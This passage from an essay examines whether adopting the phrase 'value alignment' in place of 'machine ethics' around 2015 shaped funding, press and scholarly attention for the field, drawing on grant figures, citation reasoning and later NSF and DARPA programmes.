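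Real applications would be better evidence, but the Institute has never published the rejected ones, so the success rate of proposals with "ethics" or "ethical" in their titles is unknown. Four such proposals won. If ten were submitted, 40% succeeded, far more than the one in eight for the competition as a whole. If eighty were submitted, only 5% succeeded.

### What the phrase may still have done

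The wording still mattered. "Machine ethics" brings to mind Kant, Bentham and long-running disputes in moral philosophy, and many AI researchers at Wallach's workshops doubted that ethicists had much to offer them. Russell tied "value alignment" to utility functions, rewards and an existing method for inferring what people want. A graduate student in machine learning could start working on it without first taking a position in moral philosophy, though she might take one without noticing.

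The field needed a usable vocabulary in 2015. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they did not know what kinds of research were eligible. When Open Philanthropy described the winning projects, it wrote of making advanced systems "aligned with human values", so this language had reached at least one funder by the end of the competition. A year later, it included MIRI's early work on "the value alignment problem" among its reasons for supporting the institute.

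The phrase may therefore have worked more slowly than the complaint implies. It could have attracted researchers first, and their papers and workshops would have made the subject look like a normal part of AI. Funders who already worried about catastrophe would then have had more good proposals to choose from. Most of the money came after 2015, which fits this account.

The same facts fit equally well with researchers being drawn by the method and adopting the phrase along with it. Russell's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was mathematics that would have been publishable under any name. To tell whether the name or the method attracted researchers, one would need the same work to have circulated under two names, and Russell used only one.

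### Attention

Machine ethics had already attracted some attention before Puerto Rico. The Navy grant was covered in Defense One, where Tucker quoted Wallach saying the research needed to begin at once, and in a Smithsonian Magazine article on whether robots could learn morality. In the same week as Tucker's article, Arkin and the roboticist Noel Sharkey were due to debate the question at the United Nations.

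But much of this attention was about weapons, and some of it was hostile. Sharkey thought the Navy's robots might end up with some rules of ethics but "won't really care", and he found the idea of extending such a system to lethal weapons deeply troubling. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, wanted a moratorium on autonomous armed robots. The term "value alignment" wasn't associated with weapons when it was introduced, which may have made it easier for civilian AI researchers to adopt, though nobody seems to have given that as a reason.

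The 2015 programme then attracted what Open Philanthropy called "a reasonable amount of press coverage", even though volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute and no public relations professional worked on the grants. Musk's name explains much of the coverage. The announcement also came in the week a new Terminator film opened, and Kumar quotes Tegmark complaining that the Terminator scenario distracts people from the real issues. Reporters had plenty to write about without using the term "value alignment".

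Scholarly attention is harder to judge. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that citations of *Moral Machines* were rising, which is evidence against the idea that value alignment had pushed the older field out of sight. But he was talking about his own book and gave no figures, and a book's citations can rise while the share of papers citing it falls. Suppose a book gets 50 citations in a year when scholars publish 200 papers on ethics and AI, and 100 citations in a later year when they publish 2,000. Its citations have doubled, but the share of those papers citing it could have fallen from one in four to one in twenty.

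Yearly counts of papers that use each phrase would be better evidence than one author's remark, but they could mislead. Machine ethics has gone by several names, so a search for that one would miss some of the work. A search for "alignment" would pick up papers on matching sequences of words or genes. Even "value alignment" doesn't reliably show whose work researchers were reading, because Kim and his co-authors used it in 2018 for the Andersons' own program. Their paper would count towards the newer name while drawing attention to the older research. Counting how often alignment researchers cite particular machine ethics papers would be more informative than counting either phrase.

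### Public money since 2015

Government agencies have continued to fund research on machine ethics under names other than alignment. Campus Technology's *Researchers Land Nearly $600,000 to Study Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reported an NSF award of $556,000 to researchers at three American universities. Nicholas Evans, the philosopher who led the project, gave the example of a car programmed to minimise deaths, which may run its lone passenger off the road to spare a car with two people in it. People might refuse to buy such a car.

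DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is much larger. It aims to create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems deal with ethically difficult situations. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) announced a multiyear contract for its academics and colleagues at the University of New South Wales. According to The New Republic, DARPA's budget request allotted the programme $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. The 2025 request alone is more than three times the total for the 37 awards of 2015, though actual spending may differ.

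Machine ethics fits this programme fairly well. DARPA wants to measure ethical performance more than to build moral reasoning into machines, but the Andersons had planned something similar in their third NSF project. Their "Ethical Turing Test" would compare the robot's choices with those of ethicists. Evidently, this kind of work could get a large sum without the phrase "value alignment".

The New Republic reports that DARPA divided the work among several applicants, including the weapons manufacturers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher on one of the rejected teams complained that it was "kind of an Onion headline" that the company building AI weapons would be paid to work out the weapons' ethics.
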